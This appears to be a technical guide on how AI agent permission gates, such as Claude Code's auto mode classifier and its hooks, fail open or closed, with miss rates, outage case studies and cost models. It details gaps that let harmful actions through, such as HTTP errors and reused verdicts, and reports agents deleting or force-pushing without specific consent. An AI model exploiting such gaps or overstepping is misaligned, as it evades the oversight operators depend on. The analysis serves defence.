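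The table shows what happens when a script runs as a hook before a tool call with `onFailure` set to `continue`. "No" means the hook doesn't stop the action, though another check, such as the auto mode classifier, still might.

| How the hook ends | Does it block the action? |
|---|---|
| Exit code 2 | Yes, even if its output says "allow" |
| Exit code 0 or 1, with a valid denial in JSON | Yes |
| Exit code 1, with plain text or no output | No |
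| Exit code 0, with malformed JSON | No |
| The script can't start, for example because its path is wrong | No |
| The script times out | No |

Claude Code shows a "hook error" notice when a hook fails in certain ways, such as exiting with code 1 without valid JSON. Anthropic advises operators to watch for this notice the first time they use a hook that enforces a policy, since a hook with a mistyped path will never run. In an unattended run, there may be nobody to see the notice. Since version 2.1.295, operators can set `onFailure` to `block`, which stops the action when the hook fails. Anthropic lists that option for hooks that run a script or contact a web address, but not for hooks that call an external MCP tool. If the MCP tool reports an error, the action continues.

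Hooks that contact a web address can also fail to block an action. According to Armadillo, a third-party summary of Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code treats an HTTP error as a failed hook, and the action proceeds. If a web service refuses the deletion in the usual way, with an error such as 403 ("forbidden"), the deletion still runs. To block it, the service has to return a success code with the denial in the body of the reply.

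In the Agents SDK, the confusion can come from exceptions, the signals a program raises when something goes wrong. Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard*, which covers the security company's add-on for the SDK, tells developers not to refuse a tool call by raising an exception. The exception may stop the whole run, or the SDK's default error handler may absorb it. The add-on instead returns an explicit rejection, and the tool doesn't run. By default, OpenAI's separate Guardrails library reports a guardrail that can't run as not triggered. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe mode", although the action continues.

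### When one verdict covers several actions

Checking every action separately can be slow, so some gates reuse an earlier verdict. Auto mode does this when a command running in Claude Code's sandbox tries to access the network. If an installation opened 200 connections to the same package server, one after another, and each check took a second, checking them all would add more than three minutes. Since version 2.1.198, Claude Code has checked the server's address and port once and reused the verdict for a limited time.

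| Verdict on the address and port | Claude Code reuses it until |
|---|---|
| Allow | New content enters the conversation |
| Deny, in an interactive session | The current turn ends |
| Deny, in an unattended run | The run ends |
| Deny because the conversation is too long for the classifier | New content arrives or compaction shortens the conversation |

The reused verdict applies to the destination, whatever data a later connection carries. If the classifier allows a connection to a storage server to upload test logs, a second connection could send customer invoices there without another network check. An "allow" expires when new content arrives, which limits this risk. The command that opens the connection also gets its own review, unless one of the user's rules exempts it.

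A mistaken "deny" can last longer than a mistaken "allow". If the classifier wrongly refuses the package server early in an unattended run, Claude Code will refuse it for the rest of the run. Someone investigating might find dozens of failed connections and count each as a separate classifier error, when Claude Code was reusing one wrong verdict. Logs should show whether a verdict was new or reused.

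The Prisma AIRS plugin reuses verdicts in a riskier way, because one of its hooks restricts tools based on the stored scan result for the incoming message. "Clear out the storage we're not using" contains nothing malicious and could easily pass that scan, but passing is little evidence that the agent should delete a particular bucket. To scan the deletion itself, operators need a different hook, `prisma-airs-tool-guard`.

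AISIX can also skip checks on old messages. Many agents resend the whole conversation with each request, so one old message that breaks a rule can block every later request. With `input_messages` set to `latest_turn`, guardrails check only what has been added since the model's last reply, though the gateway still forwards the earlier messages to the model. If a guardrail that fails open let an old message through during an outage, it won't check that message later.

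A person's approval can also cover later actions they haven't seen. In modes where Claude Code asks before changing its own settings, one of the answers offered approves all such changes for the rest of the session, so someone who picks it to allow a harmless change also approves any that follow.

A reused verdict should lapse when the rules behind it change. Claude Code discards all stored network verdicts if the user changes the permission mode or the rules. If the user switches modes while a check is running, and the new mode wouldn't have triggered that check, Claude Code discards the verdict and either asks the user or denies the action.

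## Why does a working gate allow harmful actions?

Even a gate set to fail closed can let the bucket deletion through, and the company then loses its invoices. This happens when the request reaches the gate, the verdict comes back in time and the software enforces it, but the verdict is a mistaken "allow". The gate's model may have misjudged the request, lacked a fact it needed, or followed a rule that somebody had changed.

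### Why a second stage adds misses

The auto mode classifier has two stages. In the first, the model leans towards blocking and gives a one-word answer, yes to block or no to allow. If the answer is no, the action runs. Otherwise, the model rereads the same material with a different final instruction and reasons before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely necessary.

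Anthropic published these results in March 2026, when the classifier ran on its Sonnet 4.6 model:

| Test set | Rate | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data-theft attempts | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage examines only what the first has flagged. It can clear an action but can't add a block, so the two stages together can never miss less than the first stage does alone. If *m*₁ is the first stage's miss rate and *c* is the share of flagged harmful actions that the second stage clears, the overall miss rate is:

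*m* = *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁) × *c*

For the 52 real cases, *m*₁ is 0.066 and *m* is 0.17, which makes *c* about 0.11. The second stage therefore cleared about one in nine of the dangerous actions that the first had caught, compared with about one in 25 for the synthetic thefts. In the same tests, it also cleared about 95% of the false alarms, cutting them from 850 to 40 in 10,000 calls. The second stage can't reduce misses, so even a perfect one would leave the miss rate on the 52 real cases at 6.6%.

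The first stage alone would be hard to work with. Auto mode pauses and returns to asking the user after 20 blocks in a session. At the first stage's false-alarm rate of 8.5%, harmless actions alone would reach that limit after about 235 checks, compared with about 5,000 at the 0.4% rate for both stages together. Users who repeatedly reached the limit might well turn the gate off. Another design could refer an action to a person whenever the two stages disagree, which would keep the first stage's low miss rate if the person always answered correctly. At these rates, the person would also get about 810 questions about harmless actions in every 10,000 calls. That is too many for ordinary coding, but the design might suit an agent that takes a few dozen risky actions a day.

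The 17% rate is based on only 52 cases, so each one moves it by almost two percentage points. The cases also come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set can't include overstepping that nobody noticed.

### Mistaking a related request for permission

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the command as dangerous because it would delete something or overwrite a shared repository's history (a force-push), but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. In one case, the user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) without mentioning force-pushing. In another, the classifier treated the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session as approval for the new one.

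The classifier recognizes that the deletion is dangerous but misjudges how much the user's words authorize, so stronger warnings about deletion wouldn't fix the error. Anthropic says it tried rewording the instructions and found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It also tested a version that received only the agent's tool calls, without the user's messages. That version had the lowest miss rate because it couldn't misread a message as consent, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

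Under the documented rule, consent must be specific. According to Anthropic, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, while "force-push this branch" does. By that standard, "clear out the storage we're not using" shouldn't authorise deleting the invoice bucket, but a message naming the bucket and asking the agent to delete it should. The classifier still has to apply the standard to each message, and most of the examined misses occurred at that step. For a few actions, auto mode has hard rules that no consent can override. The built-in one blocks sending data outside the organisation, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

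*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) describes a benchmark for this skill. Each scenario keeps the request, the policy and the effect fixed and changes only the evidence of authorisation, such as the scope of a grant, its status or who issued it. A guardrail can't do well by reacting to how dangerous the operation looks, because the operation stays the same within each scenario. Operators could build similar pairs from their own work, such as a bucket deletion after a vague request and the same deletion after a request that names the bucket. A change to the gate is an improvement only if it blocks the first deletion and still allows the second.

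### An independent test with 128 ambiguous requests

People often quote an 81% miss rate for auto mode alongside Anthropic's 17%. The 81% comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate*, in which Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested requests where the user's aim is clear but the exact targets may not be. They chose four routine infrastructure tasks: cancelling computing jobs, deleting stored files, deleting code branches and restarting services. For each task they wrote 32 prompts, varying how explicit the request was, how many items it might match and whether it concerned a low-risk or high-risk environment. One of the vaguer prompts includes the words "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention".

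Every prompt came with a list of the items the user had authorised, derived mechanically from the ticket number, the owner and the environment. An action was unsafe if it touched anything else. The agent ran on Sonnet 4.6 in isolated containers with simulated command-line tools. It attempted 253 actions that would change something, and a second model, Claude Opus, judged each one against the list. A person rechecked 50 of the judgements and agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would have changed the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

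| Job | Unsafe actions allowed | Of these, skipped the classifier | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cancelling jobs | 17 of 32 | 2 | 6 of 57 |
| Deleting stored files | 78 of 84 | 49 | 1 of 4 |
| Deleting branches | 17 of 22 | 0 | 2 of 10 |
| Restarting services | 3 of 4 | 0 | 13 of 40 |
| All | 115 of 142 | 51 | 22 of 111 |

The 81% is 115 of 142 unsafe actions, including 51 file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check. The classifier examined the other 91 and allowed 64 of them, or 70.3%, which is the figure to compare with Anthropic's 17%. On that comparison, 53 points of the 64-point gap between 81% and 17% come from actions the classifier examined, and the other 11 come from actions that skipped it.

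The split changes if the skipped actions are added first. If the classifier had missed only 17% of the 91 actions it examined, the 51 skipped edits would still have raised the overall rate to about 47%, an increase of 30 points. The two causes overlap, because at its actual miss rate the classifier would probably have allowed about 36 of the 51 edits even if it had examined them. The skipped actions therefore account for between 11 and 30 points of the gap, and harder cases account for the rest, which is at least half. Fixing either cause alone would leave a serious problem. Even a perfect classifier would have let 51 of the 142 unsafe actions (36%) run, because it never examined them.

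"Harder cases" also loosely covers everything else that differed between the two tests. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised items next to each other, while Anthropic's rates come from accidental overstepping in real work. Ji and colleagues caution that the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable.

The number of skipped actions depends heavily on the test environment. When the agent couldn't find the expected command, it edited a local file that listed the stored objects, and the test counted this as deleting them. Editing such a file wouldn't delete a real cloud bucket. The result matters more for teams that use a program to create and delete real resources based on settings in project files. Even then, applying the edited settings may require another command that the gate does check.

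Leniency alone doesn't explain the classifier's errors in this test, because it also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it examined (31.9%). A stricter threshold would have caught more harmful actions but blocked more safe ones. Over all actions, the false-alarm rate rose from 9.2% in the low-risk environments to 34.8% in the high-risk ones, while the miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. The classifier seems to have responded more to how risky the setting looked than to whether the user had authorised the particular item, which fits Anthropic's own diagnosis. Auto mode also had little practical benefit, since the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with it and 29.7% without any gate, and most of that improvement came from service restarts.

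None of these figures describes the gate that operators run today. Anthropic says that by September 2026 the classifier ran on Sonnet 5 by default. Version 2.1.195 had also added a rule against changes to a shared computing cluster that affect more than the resource the user named. Version 2.1.200 had added a rule against deleting stored data or services that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. Both rules address the kind of mistake seen in the April test, but someone would have to repeat the test to measure how much they help. Anthropic's newer figures come from different test sets.

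| Source | Miss rate | Test set | Gate tested |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Anthropic | 17% | 52 real cases of overstepping | March 2026, on Sonnet 4.6 |
| Anthropic | 5.7% | 1,000 synthetic data-theft attempts | March 2026, on Sonnet 4.6 |
| Ji and colleagues | 70.3% of examined actions; 81.0% of all | 128 ambiguous requests | April 2026; no version number |
| Anthropic | 11% | 1,053 planted dangerous commands | Reported August 2026; no version number |
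| Anthropic | 7%, previously 12% | Synthetic attacks by an outside firm | Reported August 2026, after changes to the classifier |

The drop from 12% to 7% is the only before-and-after comparison in the table. The column's figures of 17%, 11% and 7% don't establish steady progress, because they come from different tests whose relative difficulty is unknown.

### Facts the gate doesn't have

The gate would need information about the environment to judge whether a particular job or bucket belongs to the user, but auto mode withholds command output from the classifier to keep hostile text out. Anthropic found that including the output along with the agent's own prose made the classifier worse on cases of overstepping, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read. Without the output, the classifier can't trace where a detail came from. If an agent proposes to cancel "job abc123" and the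 user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a list or made it up.

Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps one at a time. Claude Code now runs `git status` before a command that would discard uncommitted work and shows the classifier whether there is any work to lose. Since version 2.1.205, the classifier has also blocked forced deletions of whole folders when the target is a variable whose value appeared only in command output. The block lifts once the agent writes out the actual path, which identifies the folder to the classifier but doesn't show what it contains.

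Operators can supply missing facts. Anthropic says that since version 2.1.236, a hook that runs after a tool call can attach a note for the classifier in a field named `classifierContext`. For example, after the agent lists the storage buckets, a hook could look up each one in the company's records and note which ones hold billing data. The note should contain facts that the operator's own software has established. If the hook copies the command's output instead, the classifier will see any hostile text in it, which the design otherwise keeps out.

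Other facts are missing because nobody has read the code that a command would run. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally removes temporary build files and rebuilds a program. The project's Makefile determines what the command deletes. In one of the paper's two workspaces it removes a build folder, and in the other it removes the source code and its history. A gate that receives only the command gets the same input in both cases. Auto mode's instructions tell the classifier to examine scripts that the agent wrote during the session, but the classifier's input doesn't normally include the contents of scripts that were already in the project.

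Wu and colleagues built a gate named Caper that first runs each command in a sealed container and gives the approving model a short report of what changed. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. They tested it on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that destroys a file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. One of the six was auto mode with an OpenAI model in place of its normal classifier, so its result doesn't measure the product Anthropic ships. The method works only for changes that software can undo. Caper keeps the container off the network, so for the bucket deletion it could report an attempted connection to the storage provider, but not that the invoices would be gone.

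Handing work to a subagent can make a request look more authorised than it is, because inside the subagent the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages. If the main agent misreads "clear out the storage" and tells a subagent to delete the invoice bucket, the input to the classifier checking the subagent contains an explicit order to delete it. Anthropic says this is why it checks a task before the subagent starts, when the classifier can still compare the task with what the user wrote.

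Compaction can also remove the user's own messages. The agent can't lift a boundary such as "don't touch anything to do with billing" by deciding that some condition has been met, but the boundary is still lost if compaction removes the message that set it. If a later request to clear out storage survives, the classifier receives that permission without the billing restriction.

Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee. It can block the storage tool's delete command, but it matches the text of commands, so it can't cover "anything to do with billing". A broader instruction like that can go in `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions that both the agent and the classifier read. The instruction shouldn't then depend on an old message staying in the conversation, though the classifier could still misjudge whether an unlabelled bucket counts as billing.

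### Rules that somebody has changed

A classifier can follow its rules correctly and still allow a deletion if the rule against it is gone. Auto mode's rules are plain-English sentences in lists that operators can edit. According to Anthropic, `hard_deny` rules always block an action, and `soft_deny` rules block it unless an exception under `allow` applies or the user has specifically asked for the action.

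An operator's own list replaces the entire built-in list unless it includes the entry `"$defaults"`. Suppose an administrator adds a single `soft_deny` rule against deleting billing buckets and leaves out `"$defaults"`. This removes the built-in soft rules, including those on force-pushes, production deployments and mass deletion of cloud storage. The invoice bucket is named after an old project, so the new rule may not catch it either. The gate still returns verdicts, and the administrator believes it has become stricter. The same omission in `hard_deny` removes the built-in rule against sending data outside.

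Naming sensitive systems can narrow protection in a similar way. By default, the classifier treats any host with "prod" or "production" in its name as sensitive. Once an operator lists particular hosts, the protective rules apply to those hosts instead. If the operator lists `prod-eu` but forgets `prod-us`, `prod-us` loses its protection. The setup command `/auto-mode-setup` causes a milder version of this problem. It copies the built-in environment descriptions into the user's settings but omits `"$defaults"`, so the user won't automatically get later improvements to those descriptions.

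Organisations can distribute rules to all their developers through managed settings. Developers can't delete those rules, but they can add their own, and an `allow` entry in a developer's settings overrides a matching `soft_deny` rule from the organisation. If the organisation forbids deleting storage buckets and a developer adds an exception for old test buckets, the classifier has to decide whether the invoice bucket is an old test bucket. A limit that developers mustn't be able to relax belongs in `hard_deny` or, better, in `permissions.deny` in managed settings, which doesn't rely on the classifier. The command `claude auto-mode config` prints the rules in effect. It has to be run on the developer's machine, because the output on an administrator's machine won't include the developer's exceptions.

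Updates can change the rules as well. In March 2026, auto mode blocked direct pushes to a project's main branch by default. According to Anthropic, version 2.1.203 began allowing routine pushes to main, and version 2.1.211 extended the permission to most other branches of the same repository. An organisation that relied on the original block would have lost it by updating, without changing its own settings.

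## Which way should a gate fail, and what does each choice cost?

When the gate returns no verdict on the bucket deletion, failing closed is the safer choice. But most unreviewed actions are harmless, and if the gate stops them all, a fault in the gate takes down everything that depends on it. Whether the protection justifies that outage depends on the action.

### Weighing the expected loss against the cost of waiting

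A first decision needs three estimates. Call *p* the chance that an action is harmful when the gate has returned no verdict on it, *L* the loss if a harmful action runs, and *C* the cost of holding the action. Running it costs *p* × *L* on average and holding it costs *C*, so the operator should hold it if:

*p* × *L* > *C*

The invented figures below assume that 1 unreviewed action in 10,000 is harmful and that holding one costs $5 of a developer's time.

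| Action | Loss if harmful (*L*) | Expected loss (*p* × *L*) | Cost of holding (*C*) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Delete a storage bucket | $500,000 | $50 | $5 | Hold |
| Restart a test server | $1,000 | $0.10 | $5 | Run |

Dividing *C* by *L* gives the value of *p* at which the two choices cost the same. This value is 1 in 100,000 for the bucket and 1 in 200 for the test server. An operator who can't estimate *p* exactly only has to judge whether it is above or below that value.

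The rule assumes that a held action does no damage. But if the software sends the deletion to the gate again after the outage, the gate may wrongly allow it. With a 17% miss rate, holding the deletion would save $41.50 of the expected $50, which is still far more than holding it costs.

The right way to fail differs between actions, so a single setting for the whole gate will be wrong for some of them. tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, a practitioner's essay, recommends deciding separately for each use, and contrasts an agent action close to payments with a brainstorming chat. Where a product offers only one setting, the operator can reduce *L* instead. For example, an agent is much safer to run unchecked for ten minutes if its credentials can't delete buckets.

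The essay also suggests a middle option, in which a simpler check takes over when the gate fails. This could be a list of text patterns, a store of earlier verdicts or a small model on the same machine. A pattern list can hold the provider's delete commands and let the commands that list buckets run, even though it can't determine whether "clear out the storage we're not using" covers the invoices. The list sorts actions by potential damage, which is most of what the rule requires.

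### Where the rule breaks down

Average cost is a poor guide when the operator couldn't survive a single loss. Letting 10,000 bucket deletions run unchecked would save $50,000 in holding costs and lead, on average, to one loss of $500,000. A large company could absorb that loss and adjust its settings, but a small one might close. Other harms, such as an injury or the publication of medical records, have no sensible price. For actions that could cause such harm, the operator should skip the calculation and hold. A backup can take an action out of this group by making the harm reversible, but only if somebody has tested restoring from it.

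To apply the rule, an operator also needs a value for *p*, but harmful actions are too rare for most operators to measure it. If an operator has reviewed *n* similar actions and found none harmful, a common approximation gives 95% confidence that *p* is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that *p* is below 1 in 200 therefore takes about 600 harmless restarts of the test server. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 harmless bucket deletions, more than most operators will see. Operators can often gather enough evidence to let an action run if a mistake would do little damage, but they rarely can if the damage would be severe.

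*p* also rises if someone caused the outage to get an action through. If one outage in 100 is deliberate and half the unreviewed actions during it are harmful, the average *p* across all outages rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0051. The expected loss from restarting the test server then rises from $0.10 to $5.10, slightly more than the cost of holding the restart, so a small chance of an attack is enough to reverse the decision.

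Attackers can also exploit a gate that fails closed, because some of them want the work to stop. tianpan.co cites research in which adding a short piece of text to requests made a safety classifier block nearly all of them. An operator can limit the risks of failing open and failing closed by letting low-loss actions run for only the first few minutes of an outage. If the outage lasts longer or coincides with unusual activity, the software holds those actions too.

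### What blocking cost Cloudflare and Google

A figure like $5 makes sense when the gate holds one action and the agent works on something else, but it is too low when the gate holds everything for hours. Two large outages at internet companies give a better idea of the cost in that case, although neither involved a gate on an AI agent.

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each visit is to be automated, and customers write rules that admit or block visits by score. The company's post-mortem, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), reports that a change to database permissions that morning filled the model's configuration file with duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 features, the traits the model uses to score a visit, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit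 of 200.

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its proxy, the software that handles their traffic, to a new one, so both were in use. The same file affected each version differently, and other services failed in other ways when they lost something they depended on.

| Cloudflare service | Effect of the outage | Did it fail open or closed? |
|---|---|---|
| New proxy | Visits that needed a bot score got an error page | Closed |
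| Old proxy | Every visit got a score of zero | Closed for customers whose rules blocked bots; no effect on those who didn't use the score |
| Access, which checks people's identity before they reach an application | Most new logins failed, while existing sessions continued | Closed for new logins |
| Email Security | Email still arrived, but spam detection was less accurate | Partly open |

The new proxy crashed because its code didn't handle the error, so probably no one chose which way it would fail. tianpan.co argues that this is usual: developers often don't think of it as a decision when they write code that logs an error and continues (which fails open) or code that turns any error into a refusal (which fails closed).

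The old proxy is more instructive for operators of gates that return scores. It kept running but gave every visit a meaningless score of zero. Customers' rules treated a zero as a sign of a bot and blocked real visitors. If the proxy had returned a high score instead, the same fault would have let in every bot, and probably fewer people would have complained. A gate that can't calculate a score should return no score, so that the failure setting applies.

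Core traffic failed from about 11:20 UTC until 14:30, and Cloudflare didn't restore every service until 17:06. The software rebuilt the file every five minutes, and at first only some of the rebuilt files were faulty, so the system kept recovering. This slowed the diagnosis, partly because it led Cloudflare's engineers to suspect an attack. Bot scores took longer to recover than traffic, and at 16:04 Cloudflare (2025) was still warning customers on its status page that the scores would be affected intermittently. A customer who restored a blocking rule as soon as the site came back could have kept rejecting real visitors.

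The outage also kept customers from changing their settings. Cloudflare's dashboard was mostly working, but its login page depended on Turnstile, another Cloudflare check, which had failed, so most customers who weren't already logged in couldn't get in. When the main fault was fixed, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded the dashboard and made it hard to reach for most of another hour. The controls for a gate shouldn't sit behind the same gate. Krebs on Security's *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (2025) includes advice to separate applications so that one provider's outage doesn't spread through all of them.

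Google Cloud's outage on 12 June 2025 began in Service Control, which checks that each request to Google's services is authorised and within the customer's quota. Two weeks earlier, Google had added code for new quota checks, but nothing had triggered it during the rollout. A policy change with blank fields then reached every region within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed repeatedly worldwide, and customers received errors for valid requests. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) includes Google's full incident report.

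Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty check within 40. Recovery in one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because too many restarting copies of Service Control contacted the same database at once and overloaded it. Some products took longer, and the last recovered about seven and a half hours after the start, according to the updates in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025). GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) reports that the software-development platform, a Google customer, was affected for 2 hours and 56 minutes, and that the impact reached every user of several services.

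Google has promised to split Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that the service can still handle requests when one check fails. Failing open is sensible for quotas, because letting a customer exceed a limit for an hour does much less harm than refusing everyone's requests. It would be dangerous for authorisation, where it could let strangers read a customer's data. Google's report doesn't specify which checks the promise covers. The same reasoning favours giving each check in an AI gate its own failure setting.

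In both outages, engineers restored some services by going around the failed component. Cloudflare's engineers moved two services to an older version of the proxy, and Google's bypassed the quota check. People will probably do the same with an AI gate that blocks everything for hours. Operators should decide beforehand who may bypass it, for which actions and for how long, and should record what runs in the meantime. They also need their own way of detecting the outage. Google took about an hour to post its first notice because the outage had disabled its status page, and some customers' monitoring ran on Google Cloud and failed too.

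A more recent outage was closer to the case of an AI gate. Google Cloud (2026) reports that on 27 February a configuration change disrupted the safety-filtering service used by all its Gemini models. Customers got errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes. Pay-as-you-go customers mostly received error 429, "resource exhausted", so some may have looked for a problem in their own usage.

If an operator's agent and gate had both run on Gemini that day, the agent would have had trouble proposing actions, so holding them would have added little downtime. If only the gate had run on Gemini, failing closed would have stopped a working agent for up to two hours. If the two services fail independently, an agent available 99.9% of the time and a gate available 99.5% of the time are both available 99.4% of the time (0.999 × 0.995). Checked actions would then be unavailable for about 4.3 hours in a 30-day month,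 compared with 43 minutes for the agent alone.

### Emergency actions that don't wait for the gate

Holding back an action can be dangerous. A robot arm that is pressing on someone's hand has to let go even if its gate has crashed. For the release command, *C* includes the injury and may be far greater than *p* × *L*.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes an authorisation gate that fails closed, for robots controlled by language models. Before the robot starts work, the operator signs a mission listing the actions, objects and places it covers. The authorisation gate compares every action with the mission, a separate gate checks whether the action is physically safe, and both must accept it. The authorisation gate rejects the action if it finds an invalid signature, a missing field or out-of-date information about the robot, or if it has an internal error. If the gate crashes,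 the controller must still never run the model's raw command.

A few emergency actions follow a different policy. The operator can authorise the robot in advance to stop moving, release dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or call for help. Each action may run only under narrow conditions, because an attacker might fake an emergency, for example with a printed sign telling a delivery robot to go back to base.

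A condition can easily go missing, as it did in one of Chepuri and Srivastava's own tests. They meant to let a robot return to base only when its battery was low, but the mission didn't include that requirement, so the gate wrongly allowed the return. After they added the condition and replayed the action, the gate rejected it.

In the paper's 240 attack trials, the language models proposed 109 unauthorised actions and the gate rejected them all, but the trials tested a working gate, so the results don't cover outages. Chepuri and Srivastava call the results preliminary and note that their design doesn't prevent someone from flooding the gate with requests or cutting its power.

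A software agent could have an emergency set too. In the earlier example of an intruder copying invoices with a stolen password, cancelling the password shouldn't have to wait for the gate to recover. The operator could authorise the agent in advance to suspend one account at a time, but only after a separate monitoring system raises an alarm about that account. A mistaken suspension would lock out an employee until somebody reversed it. Deleting the account would be a poor choice for the set because a false alarm could then destroy data.

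### Referring the action to a person

A gate that can't decide, or that keeps blocking the agent, can refer the action to a person. In auto mode, after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and goes back to asking the user for approval. An unattended run has nobody to ask, so Claude Code terminates the process, according to Anthropic's March 2026 account. This can leave a task half done. If a scheduler restarts the run automatically, the denial count presumably starts again from zero, so operators should have somebody look at the termination before the work resumes.

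Before the agent reaches either limit, a denial does little harm. The agent learns why the classifier blocked the action and usually finds another way, so a false alarm adds about one retry. If false alarms were independent, then at its published false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the classifier would deny all three actions in a given run of three harmless ones about once in 16 million times. In practice, an agent that tries a similar command again is likely to get a similar answer, so three false alarms in a row are more common than that. Three denials in a row are still a good reason to involve a person.

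Human reviewers can also have a very high miss rate. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

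| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with session length.

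The table is also relevant to auto mode's fallback, which gives the user control just after the classifier has been blocking actions. Testers approved 800 (85%) of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier blocked. A real user who has just seen three denials might look more carefully, since the testers had no such warning. Having a person review the commands that the classifier allowed would have helped even less here, since testers stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous ones.

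Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used the result to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were in an unfamiliar environment with none of their own work at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer who sees the name of their own production database. But a developer who has approved prompts every day for a year may be less attentive than someone in a short study. The published results cover only dangerous commands, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the vendor randomised when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, part of the fall from 17% to 5% could be because people who click quickly see more prompts.

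Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but a model graded the sessions, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

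The decision rule can include referral. If asking a person costs *R* and the person's miss rate is *h*, the average cost of referring an action is:

*R* + *h* × *p* × *L*

The table compares the three options when asking costs $1 and holding costs $5. The careful reviewer is hypothetical and misses 10% of harmful actions. The inattentive reviewer misses 86.4%, the same share the testers missed.

| Expected loss if the action runs | Run | Hold | Ask a careful reviewer | Ask an inattentive reviewer |
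|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $0.10 | $0.10 | $5.00 | $1.01 | $1.09 |
| $10.00 | $10.00 | $5.00 | $2.00 | $9.64 |
| $50.00 | $50.00 | $5.00 | $6.00 | $44.20 |

At these prices, asking the careful reviewer is cheapest when the expected loss is between about $1.11 and $40, and asking the inattentive one is never cheapest. The comparison leaves out harmless actions that a reviewer wrongly refuses. Counting them would make referral somewhat more expensive.

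How carefully people review seems to depend on what they are asked and how often. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans presented for their approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of this difference must come from ordinary disagreement with the plans, such as preferring another design. It still suggests that people think more carefully about a few questions on important decisions than about a stream of questions on commands. For the bucket deletion, a useful question would include the bucket's name, its contents and whether a backup exists. The software should hold the action if nobody answers.

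Referral makes most sense when the action is rare and high-stakes and the reviewer has time to study it. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checked every action carefully.

### When users switch the checks off

Interruptions also lead people to remove the gate. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either used `bypassPermissions` mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43%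 allowed everything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is almost the same thing.

These users were reacting to permission prompts, so the figures don't show how many would switch off a gate that blocked their work during an outage. The incentive is similar, though, and the operator should add the expected loss from bypassing to *C*. Suppose one held action in 100 leads a user to bypass the gate for the next 1,000 actions, and the gate would have prevented an average loss of $0.50 on each. Holding an action then costs another $5 on average (0.01 × 1,000 × $0.50), which doubles the cost of holding in the earlier examples. The bucket deletion would still be worth holding, but an action with an expected loss of $7 would not.

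Developers may also keep bypassing the gate after the outage ends. A developer who switches modes to finish an urgent task may leave the gate off for weeks, and the gate's logs will show only a drop in the actions it receives. Operators can look for this by recording permission mode changes and comparing how many sessions run without the gate before and after each outage.

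## How are failure paths found before they cause harm?

An operator can decide how a gate should fail only for faults that somebody has thought of. Aircraft and nuclear plant engineers look for faults on paper by asking what would happen if each part failed, or by starting from an accident and working backwards to its causes. Both methods predict what a gate will do, and the operator then has to test those predictions on the running system.

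### Working forwards from each part

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines a system one component at a time. The analyst lists the ways the component can fail, traces each failure's effect on the whole system and records how someone would detect the failure. Finally, the analyst chooses a remedy, which may prevent the failure or only limit the damage.

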